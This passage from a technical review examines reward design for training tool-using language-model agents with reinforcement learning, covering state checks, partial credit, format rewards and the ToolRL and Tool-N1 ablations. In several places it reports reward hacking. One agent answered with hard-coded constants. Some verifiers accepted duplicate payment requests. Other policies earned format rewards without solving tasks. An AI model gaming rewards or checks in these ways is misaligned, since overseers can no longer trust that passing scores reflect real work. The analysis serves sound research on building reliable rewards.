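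Suppose α is 0.5 and the length penalty is zero. On a task that only needs reading, an idle agent earns 0.5 for leaving the database alone, and an agent that makes every reference call earns 1. GRPO cancels out the 0.5 that both receive, so the difference in their advantages comes entirely from the sequence term. On tasks that require a write, the sequence term can penalize a correct agent. An agent that reaches the right state by a valid route, but matches only half of the reference calls, earns 0.75. If the other three rollouts in its group followed the reference and earned 1, its advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had been the only one to fail the task. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by ignoring arguments whose values don't matter, such as a limit on the number of results, but a valid route that uses different tools can still lose reward.

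They tried five values of α and tested the trained models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Weighting the state and sequence terms equally did best, at 41.38%, and using either term alone did worse. This fits the argument that the final state gives too little information about reading. But the experiment reports only one score per setting, so it can't show whether read-only tasks caused the lower score with the state term alone.

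Another remedy is to test whether the agent's way of reading the data still works when the data change. In *EnvLunch*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this in a warm-up stage before ordinary training. They generate a random database query, show the agent its result and ask for a query that produces the same result. An agent could cheat by writing a query that just prints the result it was shown, so the scorer runs both queries on two or three altered copies of the database that the agent never sees. In each copy, 30% of the rows are missing from every table that had at least twenty.

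If the target result is 120 orders, the hidden query might return 84 in an altered copy of the database. A query that counts orders would also return 84, but one that just prints 120 would fail. The reward is the lowest agreement across the copies, multiplied by a bonus of up to 1.5 for using few turns. When Liu and colleagues removed the altered copies, the agent stopped querying the database and answered only with hard-coded constants. Its accuracy on 208 held-out tasks fell from 28.1% before training to 16.8%, whereas training with the copies raised it to 46.1%.

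This is strong evidence that matching a single result encourages hard-coding, at least when the agent can see the result it has to produce. The method needs something the scorer can run again, such as a query or a script, so it doesn't transfer directly to an agent that changes a booking through a conversation and a series of separate calls.

### Ambiguous tasks and unreliable environments

A state check also needs a correct final state to compare against. If Mei Davis's instructions didn't specify a refund method, the simulated customer might choose a credit card in one rollout and a gift card in the next, and an exact comparison would reject one of them. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions, ran an agent on the task, read the transcript and removed any ambiguity by hand, then repeated the process. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected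 those with few or no successes.

That is a lot of work for 165 tasks, and training can require thousands. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used language models to generate 1,000 applications with working databases, a collection they call Agent World Model. Because generated software has bugs and generated checks can define success incorrectly, their scorer has two parts. For each task, a program compares the database before and after the rollout and reports the relevant differences. An LLM judge (GPT-5) then reads this report with the transcript and returns one of four verdicts: completed (reward 1), partially completed (0.1), agent error (0) or environment error (0).

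They trained models of three sizes, using either this scorer, the judge alone or the program alone. The table gives success rates in per cent on BFCL, τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench) and MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools.

| Benchmark and model size | Judge alone | Program alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 4B | 51.92 | 55.66 | 64.50 |
| BFCL, 8B | 55.46 | 60.00 | 65.94 |
| BFCL, 14B | 65.44 | 65.04 | 70.18 |
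| τ²-bench, 4B | 15.65 | 14.93 | 22.57 |
| τ²-bench, 8B | 26.44 | 29.59 | 33.45 |
| τ²-bench, 14B | 31.03 | 29.50 | 39.03 |
| MCP-Universe, 4B | 6.70 | 6.15 | 6.70 |
| MCP-Universe, 8B | 10.62 | 5.59 | 11.17 |
| MCP-Universe, 14B | 10.62 | 8.38 | 12.29 |

The combination of program and judge came first or tied for first in every row. The program alone beat the judge alone in only three of the nine rows, although the paper says it is an improvement. A strict program that misjudges buggy environments may be no better than a judge that never sees the database. The comparison is flawed because the program could return only 1 or 0, so it gave no partial credit.

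Environment errors get a separate verdict, but the published formula gives an agent that meets a broken tool the same 0 as an agent that makes a mistake, so the policy is trained as if the fault were the agent's. The damage is probably limited, because environment errors stayed at around 4% during training and specific actions by the agent triggered most of them. Dropping rollouts with environment errors from the update would be safer.

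Chuang and colleagues, at PayPal, do without a real database. They point out that a reliable one takes a lot of work to build. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. In their system, language models simulate the customer and the tools. Another model reads the transcript and infers what the database would contain, for example a balance that is $200 higher after a successful transfer. A judge compares this proxy state with the expected one and decides whether the agent reached the goal, the agent failed, or the simulated customer caused the failure.

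The judge agreed with human experts on more than 90% of cases, and the simulated tools returned made-up information in 1.33% of them. The researchers then used the scores to select successful rollouts for supervised training. Training a 30B model on its own successful rollouts raised its score on held-out tasks only from 65.64% to 67.11%, while training it on GPT-5's raised the score to 77.34%. Neither experiment used the proxy state as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to exploit the model that infers the state. The proxy state also can't reveal side effects that the simulated tools don't report. It seems reasonable to use the proxy state to filter training data for software that doesn't exist yet, but it seems a weaker basis for a reward.

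### Changes that nobody requested

τ-bench compares the whole database, so any stray change costs the agent its reward. Other environments test a chosen list of properties and can miss changes outside it. Abrich audited two of them. One is AppWorld, and the other is WorkArena, in which agents fill in forms in business software through a browser.

Each test began with the benchmark's own correct solution. Abrich made one edit to it by hand, such as repeating the last write or filling in a field that the task didn't mention, and ran the edited solution through the benchmark's normal actions. Before the benchmark's verifier ran, a separate check of the saved data established what had changed. A pass counted as a false positive only if the separate check confirmed an unwanted effect.

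In AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks. The repeat changed the data in 15 of them, and the verifier accepted 6 of those 15. Three of the six came from a task in which the agent must request money from coworkers who haven't paid for a work dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Repeating the last write sends a fourth, so one coworker gets the same request twice. The verifier accepts this because it matches requests to coworkers by name without counting them. With a count added, the tests caught all six duplicates and still accepted every correct run.

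WorkArena's verifier accepted all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra field. A script in the web page sets a warning flag when such a field changes, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the verifier reads it. Checking after every field caught many of these changes but missed all 8 runs that filled in a text or reference field last. Another 48 planned comparisons failed for technical reasons, so they provide no evidence either way.

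Both verifiers were good at catching unfinished work. They rejected 252 of 261 runs with something missing or wrong. The other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value. Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so these figures show that the verifiers have gaps, but not how often agents make errors that the verifiers miss. Abrich's company develops tools for checking automated actions, though the code and evidence are public.

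The audit trained no policy, but it shows that three published training methods would give the duplicate payment request full reward, because they compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests. Unlike a judge that accepts empty answers, these rewards don't directly encourage the error, since the duplicate earns no more than the correct run, but they don't discourage it either. Training could still encourage duplicates indirectly if a careless habit made tasks easier to finish. For instance, resending a call that timed out takes less effort than checking whether the first one worked. Agents sent the same payment request twice without prompting in 29 of the 249 older AppWorld runs that created one, although all 29 runs failed the task.

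In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to avoid side effects. The agent tutors students and keeps records of what each student has mastered. Before training, a 27B model produced good teaching material in 169 of 180 trials, but 77 of those trials failed because of what it did to the records or the order of its work. For example, it might write a clear explanation and then log progress for a student who had submitted nothing. The training environment saves its state after every tool call, which also exposes changes that the agent later reverses. Any serious unwanted change sets the reward to zero.

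After training, trials with side effects fell from 84 to 18 of 180, and fully successful trials rose from 92 to 145. The researchers didn't train a version without the zero-reward rule, so how much the rule contributed is unknown. Part of the change looks like general caution. The model's successes rose from 13 to 30 of 30 on explanation tasks, where it should leave the student's record alone, but stayed at 12 of 30 on diagnostic tasks, which require selective updates to the record.

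### Partial credit for unfinished tasks

An all-or-nothing state check gives 0 to an agent that completes three of four required changes and 0 to one that never starts. On hard tasks, whole groups of rollouts score 0 and produce no update. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, train customer-service agents to cope with tools that fail, which makes such groups common. Their reward for an unfinished task is

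0.3 × (matched actions / required actions) × repetition factor.

A completed task earns a reward of 1, reduced for repetition and for running beyond 12 steps. The repetition factor is normally 1, but drops to 0.5 or 0 if the agent keeps making identical calls. Without partial credit, all rollouts of the same task would earn the same reward on 38% of the training tasks.

Suppose a task requires four actions, and a group has four unfinished rollouts that match none, one, two and three of them. Their rewards are 0, 0.075, 0.15 and 0.225, which GRPO converts to advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The factor of 0.3 cancels out in this group, and affects the advantages only when another rollout completes the task.

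Partial credit brings back some of the problems that state checks avoid. It depends on a list of required actions, so it can undervalue an unusual route. It can also reward attempts that have harmful side effects. An agent that makes every required change and one harmful extra change fails the final check but can still earn 0.3, the same reward as for completing the task in 47 steps or more. In some training episodes, success is impossible, and the right response is to stop and hand the problem to a person. Chen and colleagues give no reward for this, because doing so might teach the agent to give up early on tasks it could finish.

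The 38% figure shows that partial credit creates a signal, but not whether that signal improves the trained agent. An ablation in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tests this for agents that operate phone apps. The paper's method, ADMIRE, uses a language model to extract milestones from successful rollouts, such as "Search button clicked". During training, a program compares the description of each action with the next milestone and counts a match if the two texts are similar enough. This is a looser test than reading a database, since it scores what the agent appears to have done.

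ADMIRE rewards failed and successful rollouts differently. If a failed rollout reaches two of four milestones, each of its steps earns a base reward of 0.5, and the steps that reached a milestone earn a bonus. In a successful rollout, only the steps that reached a milestone earn anything beyond the reward for success. Removing the base reward from failed rollouts caused the largest drop in performance of any change tested. Adding it to successful rollouts also lowered performance, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to extra reward for steps that contributed nothing.

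On the AndroidWorld benchmark, a 7B model trained with ADMIRE completed 51 of 116 tasks (44.0%), compared with 46 (39.7%) when trained on outcomes alone and 38 (32.8%) before training. On the 21 hardest tasks, where partial credit should help most, the counts were 4, 2 and 3, too few to show much. The results as a whole support partial credit better, because ADMIRE also beat outcome-only training with a 3B model, on a second phone benchmark, and in tests with a simulated household and a shopping site.

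## Rewarding correct format and valid calls

If a program can't read an agent's tool calls, the agent makes no progress on its task and earns no partial credit. Many designers therefore add a reward for the form of the output, which they usually call a format reward. The name covers at least four different checks.

### Four checks with one name

Suppose a weather tool has a schema, a machine-readable description of its parameters, that requires a `city` as text and a number of `days` as an integer. The policy writes some reasoning between reasoning tags, and then this call between tool-call tags:

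`{"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"location": "Paris", "days": "three"}}`

| Check | What it requires | Result for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Tags in order | Reasoning, calls and answer sit between the right tags, in the right sequence | Pass |
| Parses as JSON | The call is valid JSON, a standard notation for structured data | Pass |
| Fits the schema | The tool exists, and the parameters have the right names and types | Fail: there is no `city`, and "three" is text |
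| Runs without error | The tool executes the call and returns a result | Fail |

A call that fits the schema can still fail to run, for instance if the weather service is down. None of the four checks shows whether Paris was the city the user meant.

*POINTS-Seeker* (2026), which trains search agents that work with images and text, gives one score for putting reasoning and answers inside their tags and another for making calls that fit the schema. In their empirical study of search agents, Jin and colleagues check only the tags. The tags must balance, reasoning must come before every search and before the answer, and only white space may separate the tagged blocks. They don't check what a query contains. A rollout that reasons once and answers without searching also passes, so this reward doesn't in itself encourage searching.

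### Why malformed calls can stall training

A malformed call never reaches the tool, so the policy gets no result and usually no reward. *SearchArt* treats valid format as a hard constraint because even a minor error in a call can invalidate a whole rollout. *T²PO* (2026) reports that such errors are common early in training and lists missing tags, duplicated tags and ordinary prose mixed into the action.

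Suppose a policy writes a working search call in 10% of its rollouts, answers correctly in 30% of those, and never answers correctly otherwise. Only 3% of rollouts succeed, so a group of five has a 14% chance of including a success. The same group has a 41% chance of including a working call, so a format reward produces an update about three times as often. If the share of working calls then rises to 90%, the chance of a success in a group of five rises to 79%, and the outcome reward can provide most of the training signal.

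Even with a format reward, GRPO has no learning signal when every rollout in a group is malformed, because equal rewards give each rollout an advantage of zero. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to operate a simulated computer and gives a rollout a reward of −1 if it contains an invalid call. If all K rollouts in a group fail this way, the paper replaces the zero advantage with −1/√K, which is −0.5 for four rollouts. The rollout stops at the invalid call, and the update applies only to the tokens in that step, so earlier valid steps aren't penalized.

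In *T²PO*, if an output breaks the strict format but a looser check can still find an action in it, the environment executes the action and the scorer subtracts a fixed penalty from the task reward. The policy then learns from both the result of its action and the penalty.

The main objection to format rewards is that a policy can earn them without solving the task. Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025), in *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a 3B Qwen2.5 model before training. It wrote valid JSON for 100% of the test queries, but only 6.1% of its calls were correct.

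A capable model may also follow the format already. Sun and colleagues gave no format reward because their models consistently wrote well-formed responses without one. They trained both base models, which have learned only to continue text, and instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow requests. Under GRPO, a format bonus that every rollout earns has no effect. But if several rollouts have the right answer and one of them contains a trivial formatting slip, that rollout can be penalized as much as if its answer were wrong.

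### Twelve comparisons with and without a format reward

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with exact match alone, and with a reward that also depends on format. A weight λ (lambda) sets how much format counts:

| | Correct format | Faulty format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

Each of these four values is a weighted average, (1 − λ) × answer score + λ × format score, so raising λ also reduces the weight on the answer score. When λ is above 0.5, a well-formatted wrong answer earns a higher reward than a badly formatted right one. At λ = 0.6, for example, the wrong answer earns 0.6 and the right one earns 0.4.

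In a GRPO group with one right answer in faulty format and three wrong answers in correct format, the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 at λ = 0.4 but −1.73 at λ = 0.6. At λ = 0.6, the update therefore makes the only right answer less likely.

The researchers tried weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the best for each model size, which was 0.2 for 3B and 14B and 0.4 for 7B. They warn that too large a weight may make the policy overfit to the format reward. Above 0.5, though, the formula itself rewards sacrificing answers to format.

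The table shows exact match averaged over seven question-answering datasets.

| Starting model | PPO, answer only | PPO, answer and format | GRPO, answer only | GRPO, answer and format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.312 | 0.382 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 0.325 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.319 |
| 7B base | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.350 | 0.420 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
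| 14B base | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.462 | 0.491 |
| 14B instruction-tuned | 0.433 | 0.456 | 0.446 | 0.471 |

Adding a format reward raised the average in 8 of 12 comparisons, so the paper overstates the result when it says that the reward "consistently improves final model performance". Its claim that the reward particularly helps base models is better supported. Base models improved in five of six comparisons, with an average gain of 0.040 across all six, while instruction-tuned models improved in three of six, with an average gain of 0.001. The paper's conclusion makes the weaker claim that format rewards matter in certain scenarios.

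The comparison also favours the format reward, because its runs used the best of four weights and the answer-only runs had no equivalent search. Each setting has only one score, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could be due to chance. The answer-only scores for the 7B base model match those in the original Search-R1 paper to three decimals, so they may come from older runs.

The largest gain, for the 3B base model with PPO, is harder to dismiss. It came mostly from questions that require combining several facts. Average accuracy rose by 0.134 on the four datasets of such questions and by 0.022 on the three datasets of simpler ones. On Bamboogle, accuracy rose from 0.088 to 0.323. This fits the argument that format matters most when an agent must keep a sequence of searches going, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

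Sun and colleagues saw no need for a format reward when training some of the same base models. Their setup was easier at the start, since the F1 reward gave partial credit for answers and the simulated search engine began by returning mostly useful documents. They don't report a run with a format reward, so adding one might still have helped.

Jin and colleagues also trained a 7B model that had already learned long-form reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.344 with PPO and 0.100 with GRPO, while the base model averaged 0.434 and 0.420 under the same conditions. The reasoning model struggled to start searching early in training, which the researchers attribute to weak instruction following. A format score that a rollout can earn without searching does little to help such a model start searching.

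### Keeping correctness ahead of format

A designer can avoid the problem with large λ by limiting the size of the format reward. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PORTool*, do this for an assistant that uses 21 tools, such as weather, maps and flights. They score the format of each step from 0 to 1:

| Requirement | Points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning appears inside its tags | 0.20 |
| The call appears inside its tags | 0.10 |
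| The call is valid JSON | 0.10 |
| Every call has a name and a set of arguments | 0.05 |
| The calls run successfully | 0.55 × the share that succeed |

A step without tagged reasoning earns nothing on any check. The faulty weather call above would earn 0.45. A step with two well-formed calls, one of which fails, would earn 0.725. The rubric has no separate schema check, but a call with the wrong parameters loses points when it fails to run.

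The scorer centres this value r and shrinks it:

format reward = α × (r − 0.5).

The format reward ranges from −0.25 to 0.25, which corresponds to α = 0.5. The weather call would get −0.025. For a step that leads to a single final answer, the step's reward is

γ^(T − t) × outcome + format reward,

where t is the step's position, T is the number of steps in the rollout, and γ (gamma) is 0.95. The outcome is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the agent could not complete the task, for example because a tool failed.

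Correctness must outweigh format at every step. Rollouts have at most six steps, so the outcome's smallest weight is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Regardless of format, the first step of a six-step rollout therefore earns at least 0.77 − 0.25 = 0.52 if the final answer is right and at most −0.77 + 0.25 = −0.52 if it is wrong.

Wu and colleagues give α < 2 × 0.77 = 1.55 as a sufficient condition, but it guarantees only that right answers score higher than wrong ones. If α were above 0.77, a well-formatted step in a rollout that could not complete the task might still outscore a badly formatted step that led to a right answer. They use α = 0.5, which rules out both problems.

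The researchers also tried setting γ to 0, which removes the outcome reward from every step except the last, so the earlier steps are trained only on the format reward. The model then improved more slowly and ended with a lower outcome reward.

They also added format feedback to two existing methods, GRPO and ARPO. ARPO branches into extra rollouts where the policy seems uncertain about a tool call. All the policies had supervised training first.

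| Method and model | Accuracy without format reward (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Format score without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.09 | 47.58 | 0.808, 0.826 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.08 | 42.76 | 0.834, 0.857 |
| ARPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.18 | 44.97 | 0.819, 0.827 |
| ARPO, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.27 | 34.56 | 0.784, 0.808 |

The researchers expected format feedback to help both methods. It raised the format score in all four cases, but accuracy rose with GRPO and fell with ARPO, so better formatting evidently doesn't guarantee better answers. The gain for GRPO on the 7B model is about as large as the reported spread of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 points, while both losses under ARPO are well above it. It is unclear why ARPO got worse.

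### Zero reward for text around the call

Paprunia and colleagues take a much stricter approach with small models that must output a call as bare JSON. The models often wrote a correct call but introduced it with a phrase like "This is the correct tool call". A mild penalty didn't stop this, so the researchers set the whole reward to zero if any text came before or after the JSON.

An output that passes this test earns 0.125 for valid JSON, up to 0.375 for naming the right tools and up to 0.5 for correct arguments. The JSON component was originally worth 0.5, but the researchers reduced it because models quickly learned to write valid JSON. After training, all three models wrote valid JSON every time, but their overall accuracy was 22.0%, 26.6% and 71.1%.

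Under this rule, a perfect call with a short introduction earns 0 and a bare call to the wrong tool earns 0.125. That is the reverse of the PORTool condition. The rule makes sense if the receiving program accepts only JSON, because the introduction would break the call. If the program can extract the call from surrounding text, the rule penalizes harmless text. It also prevents the model from writing out its reasoning before the call, which a format with separate reasoning tags would allow. The paper reports that the strict rule quickly stopped the extra text, but gives no accuracy scores for models trained with the milder penalty.

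Some search agents are trained with similar rules. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) gives −1 to any rollout with missing tags, even if its answer is right, and 0 to a wrong answer with all its tags. *Plan Before Search* (2026) instead adds its format and planning rewards only when the answer earns no reward. A right answer then keeps its full reward whatever its format, but the policy gets no extra reward for improving the format or planning of rollouts that already succeed.

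### Models that have already learned to call tools

Many recent models have already learned a particular call format before reinforcement learning begins, so a format reward should help them less. The most recent test supports this only in part. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after a short supervised stage on 100 rollouts from a stronger model. Removing the format penalty lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 53.42 to 52.18, with four scores falling and four rising. Skipping the supervised stage had a much larger effect, lowering the average to 48.11.

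Removing the penalty changed the average only slightly, but it changed some benchmark scores much more. The score fell from 67.26 to 58.85 on WebArena, which tests web browsing, and from 49.22 to 40.83 on OSWorld-Verified, which tests desktop use. The ClawEval score rose from 54.67 to 61.00, although the mean score on that benchmark barely changed, so most of the rise came from tasks that just cleared the pass mark. The researchers suggest that format matters most for agents that click and type in graphical interfaces, where a program must parse each action correctly. But the score on CUA-Gym, another test of graphical interfaces, rose slightly without the penalty.

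Other ablations found larger effects. In *Atlas* (2026), which trains a policy to route tasks to other models and tools, removing the format reward led to malformed calls and lowered average accuracy from 59.4% to 53.3%. *MetaForge* (2026) removed three auxiliary rewards one at a time, and performance fell most without the format reward. *RecThinker* (2026), a recommendation agent, also did worse without a format reward, though its accuracy reward mattered more.

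*Maestro* (2026) trains a 4B model to call on other models and skills. Without a format reward, the model often wrote both a search and an answer in the same turn, although the rules allow only one. These calls failed, so the small model mostly had to answer alone. Removing the format reward hurt accuracy more than removing the outcome reward, because even poorly chosen calls to stronger models were more useful than none.

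A format reward probably matters less when the model already knows the format. *STVG-R1* (2026), which locates objects in videos and uses no tools, found nearly identical training curves with and without a format reward, and attributed this to the model's existing support for the required tags. For tool use, the evidence is indirect. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with either the JSON call format the models knew from earlier training or the simpler search tags of Search-R1. With only an outcome reward, Qwen3-8B averaged 49.49 with the JSON format and 42.40 with the search tags. Across two models and four training methods, the familiar format did better in six of eight comparisons.

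The choice of format can matter as much as a reward for following it. If a model has already been trained to use tools, keeping its existing format is an easy first step. A base model has no such format, and Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Base did well with simple tags, averaging 45.52. When they tried JSON in three different ways, the same model could not write it reliably and training failed completely. A reward for valid JSON should help most with a model like this, provided it writes a valid call at least occasionally.

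## Rewarding the right tool, parameter names and argument values

A tool call can pass every format check and still book the wrong flight. Catching this mistake requires knowing what the call should have been. Some training datasets supply a reference call for each step, which is assumed to be correct. A scorer can then give credit for each part of the policy's call that matches the reference, or only if the whole call matches. Published comparisons of these two rules disagree.

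### How ToolRL scores a call

In ToolRL, Qian and colleagues add up three scores:

- Name overlap is the number of tool names that appear in both the predicted and the reference calls, divided by the number that appear in either.
- Parameter-name overlap is the same fraction for the parameter names of a reference call and the predicted call paired with it, summed over all reference calls.
- Value agreement is the number of reference parameters to which the policy gave exactly the reference value.

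The scorer pairs predicted calls with reference calls in whichever way gives the highest total, so the policy can write several calls in any order. The highest possible total is

S_max = 1 + (number of reference calls) + (number of reference parameters),

and the scorer rescales the actual total S:

correctness reward = 6 × S / S_max − 3.

This lies between −3 and 3. Correct format adds 1 point, so a perfect output earns 4.

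Suppose a customer wants to fly from Boston to Denver on 12 May. The reference is one call to `book_flight` with an origin, a destination and a date, so S_max is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

| What the policy calls | Name | Parameter names | Values | Correctness reward | Total with format | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference call | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| The same call with 13 May as the date | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
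| The same call without a date | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| The reference call and a weather lookup | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| No tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Two bookings, for 12 May and 13 May | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The call with the wrong date gets 4 of the 5 points, for a reward of 1.8, or 2.8 with the format point. An all-or-nothing reward gives it 0. Executing the call would give the customer a ticket for the wrong day.

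The last row shows a gap in the published formula, which compares sets of tool names. A set contains each name only once, so the reward doesn't penalize a second booking, and a policy that hasn't determined the right date can book both days. The formula also doesn't require the tool name to match before parameters count, so a call to `cancel_flight` with the right route and date would earn 1.8, the same as booking the wrong day. *ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates the reward with that requirement, which lowers the reward for the cancellation to −3.

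*TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version. It adds the overlap of tools to the average overlap of parameters, so choosing the right tool is always worth half of the correctness reward. In ToolRL, choosing the right tool is worth a smaller share as the number of parameters grows.

### Partial credit and the wrong day

The argument for partial credit is that a policy still learning to call tools seldom gets a whole call right. Suppose it always picks the right tool and parameter names but gets each of three values right only 30% of the time, independently. Then 2.7% of its calls are perfect, and a group of four rollouts has a 10% chance of containing one. An all-or-nothing reward produces no update from the other 90% of groups. Under ToolRL's reward, the calls in about 95% of groups don't all get the same score, so the policy can learn to prefer a call with two right values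 to a call with one.

The objection to partial credit is that a call with two correct values may still be useless if another is wrong. Booking the wrong day is arguably worse than making a call that fails, because a failed call changes nothing. Yet ToolRL's reward gives the wrong booking a score much closer to that of a perfect call than to that of no call.

How much harm this does depends on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose one rollout makes the reference call, one books the wrong day and two call no tool. Their rewards are 4, 2.8, −3 and −3, which GRPO converts to advantages of 1.18, 0.81, −0.99 and −0.99. The update therefore reinforces booking the wrong day, with about two thirds of the weight given to the correct booking. An all-or-nothing reward would give the wrong booking an advantage of −0.58. Later in training, when every rollout calls the right tool, a group might contain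 one correct booking and three for the wrong day. The wrong bookings then get −0.58 under either rule. Partial credit therefore encourages near misses mainly while worse attempts are still common. It stops once the policy sometimes produces the right value, but if the policy never does, near misses remain the best calls in their groups.

ToolRL also gives every parameter the same weight, whether it holds the travel date or a seat preference. With one wrong value, a call with ten parameters gets a correctness reward of 2.5, while a call with three gets 1.8. A wrong value therefore lowers the reward less in calls with more parameters, even when it is the most important value.

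### What ToolRL's experiments found

Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples. Half came from ToolACE, a general tool-use dataset that includes requests the model should answer without a tool. A quarter came from xLAM, whose examples often need several calls in one turn, and a quarter from a version of Hammer with randomised tool and parameter names, so the model has to read the tool descriptions. They split longer conversations into single steps and put the earlier dialogue in the prompt. They trained with GRPO for 15 epochs, using four rollouts per example and no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

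The table shows overall accuracy on BFCL in per cent. The supervised models learned from the same 4,000 examples.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised | PPO with ToolRL's reward | GRPO with ToolRL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.41 | 40.67 | 38.32 | 46.20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.04 | 41.97 | 51.15 | 52.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.97 | 36.53 | 46.68 | 58.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.09 | 44.16 | 42.98 | 44.10 |

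GRPO clearly beat supervised training on the three Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. The gains were mostly on single-step tasks. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the 7B model rose from 4.25% to 18.12%, but the other three trained models stayed below 4%. The low multi-turn scores are unsurprising, because training scored each step separately and always continued from the dataset's version of the conversation.

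These results support the training method as a whole but don't isolate the effect of partial credit. The granularity ablation tests partial credit by making the reward stricter in three steps. The "exact names" reward requires the full sets of tool names and parameter names to match but still scores values one by one. The "exact arguments" reward gives credit for a call's arguments only if all of them match. The "exact set" reward gives credit only if the entire set of calls matches. All versions keep the format point.

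| Model | Original | Exact names | Exact arguments | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.20 | 40.71 | 37.65 | 36.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.98 | 52.06 | 51.36 | 51.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.10 | 39.82 | 38.62 | 35.95 |

The original reward did best on all three models, though it beat the strictest version by only 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-3B. Only the Llama result fits the usual explanation that partial credit helps a policy learn to build calls. With the strictest reward instead of the original, the Llama model's accuracy on BFCL's main set of synthetic calls fell from 74.38% to 52.00%, while its accuracy on requests that none of the available tools can serve stayed at about 62%. On the 1.5B model, accuracy on synthetic calls hardly changed (77.96% and 76.44%), but accuracy on requests without a suitable tool fell from 56.44% to 12.24%. Most of the 1.5B model's loss apparently came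 from calling tools when it should have called none, which partial credit for arguments isn't meant to prevent.

Qian and colleagues also tested a length reward, to see whether longer reasoning improves tool use. It adds the length of the reasoning divided by a target of 512, capped at 1. The 1.5B model's reasoning grew longer, but its accuracy fell from 46.20% to 33.23%. The 3B Qwen model's accuracy fell from 52.98% to 48.89%, while the Llama model's rose slightly, from 44.10% to 44.98%. When the target doubled during training, the 1.5B model's accuracy was lower still, at 28.51%. With the fixed target, that model correctly declined to call a tool in only 4.52% of cases where none was suitable. The researchers attribute the losses to overthinking. When all the calls in a group are equally good, GRPO may also contribute by magnifying small reward differences.

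### Tool-N1's all-or-nothing reward

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, reached the opposite conclusion about partial credit. Their reward is 1 if the reasoning and the call are inside the right tags and the call matches the reference in tool name and every argument, and 0 otherwise. They compare parsed calls, not raw text, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter. They trained on data from xLAM and ToolACE, again split into single steps.

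The trained 7B model, Tool-N1-7B, scored 84.82% on BFCL's single-turn tasks, compared with 83.97% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The size of the gain from training is uncertain, because the paper reports 76.95% for the untrained model in one comparison and 67.54% in another. ToolRL's overall scores also include multi-turn tasks, so they are not comparable with these single-turn scores.

Zhang and colleagues then tried partial credit on the 7B model. A rollout with a wrong call could receive 0.2 for correct reasoning format and, in one version, another 0.2 for the right function names. The "real" column covers requests from real users.

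| Reward | Synthetic tasks | Real tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 89.25 | 80.38 | 84.82 |
| Partial credit for format | 87.83 | 79.64 | 83.74 |
| Partial credit for format and function names | 88.54 | 76.61 | 82.58 |
| All-or-nothing, no reasoning format required | 87.63 | 76.24 | 81.94 |

They attribute the lower scores to reward hacking, in which the model learns superficial features such as format instead of correct calls. The scores alone can't confirm this, since a noisier signal could produce the same drop. Tool-N1's accuracy rose during training without any increase in response length, which is consistent with ToolRL's finding on longer reasoning.

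The two papers tested different forms of partial credit. In the Tool-N1 experiment, a call with two of three arguments right earns 0.4, and so does a call with none right. This partial credit rewards what the policy learns early and adds nothing for correct arguments, which are harder. Feng and colleagues found that models learn tool names and parameter names at about the same time, but take much longer to learn values. ToolRL also rewards correct values. Tool-N1's result is therefore good evidence against rewarding only format and names, but weak evidence against rewarding each correct argument.

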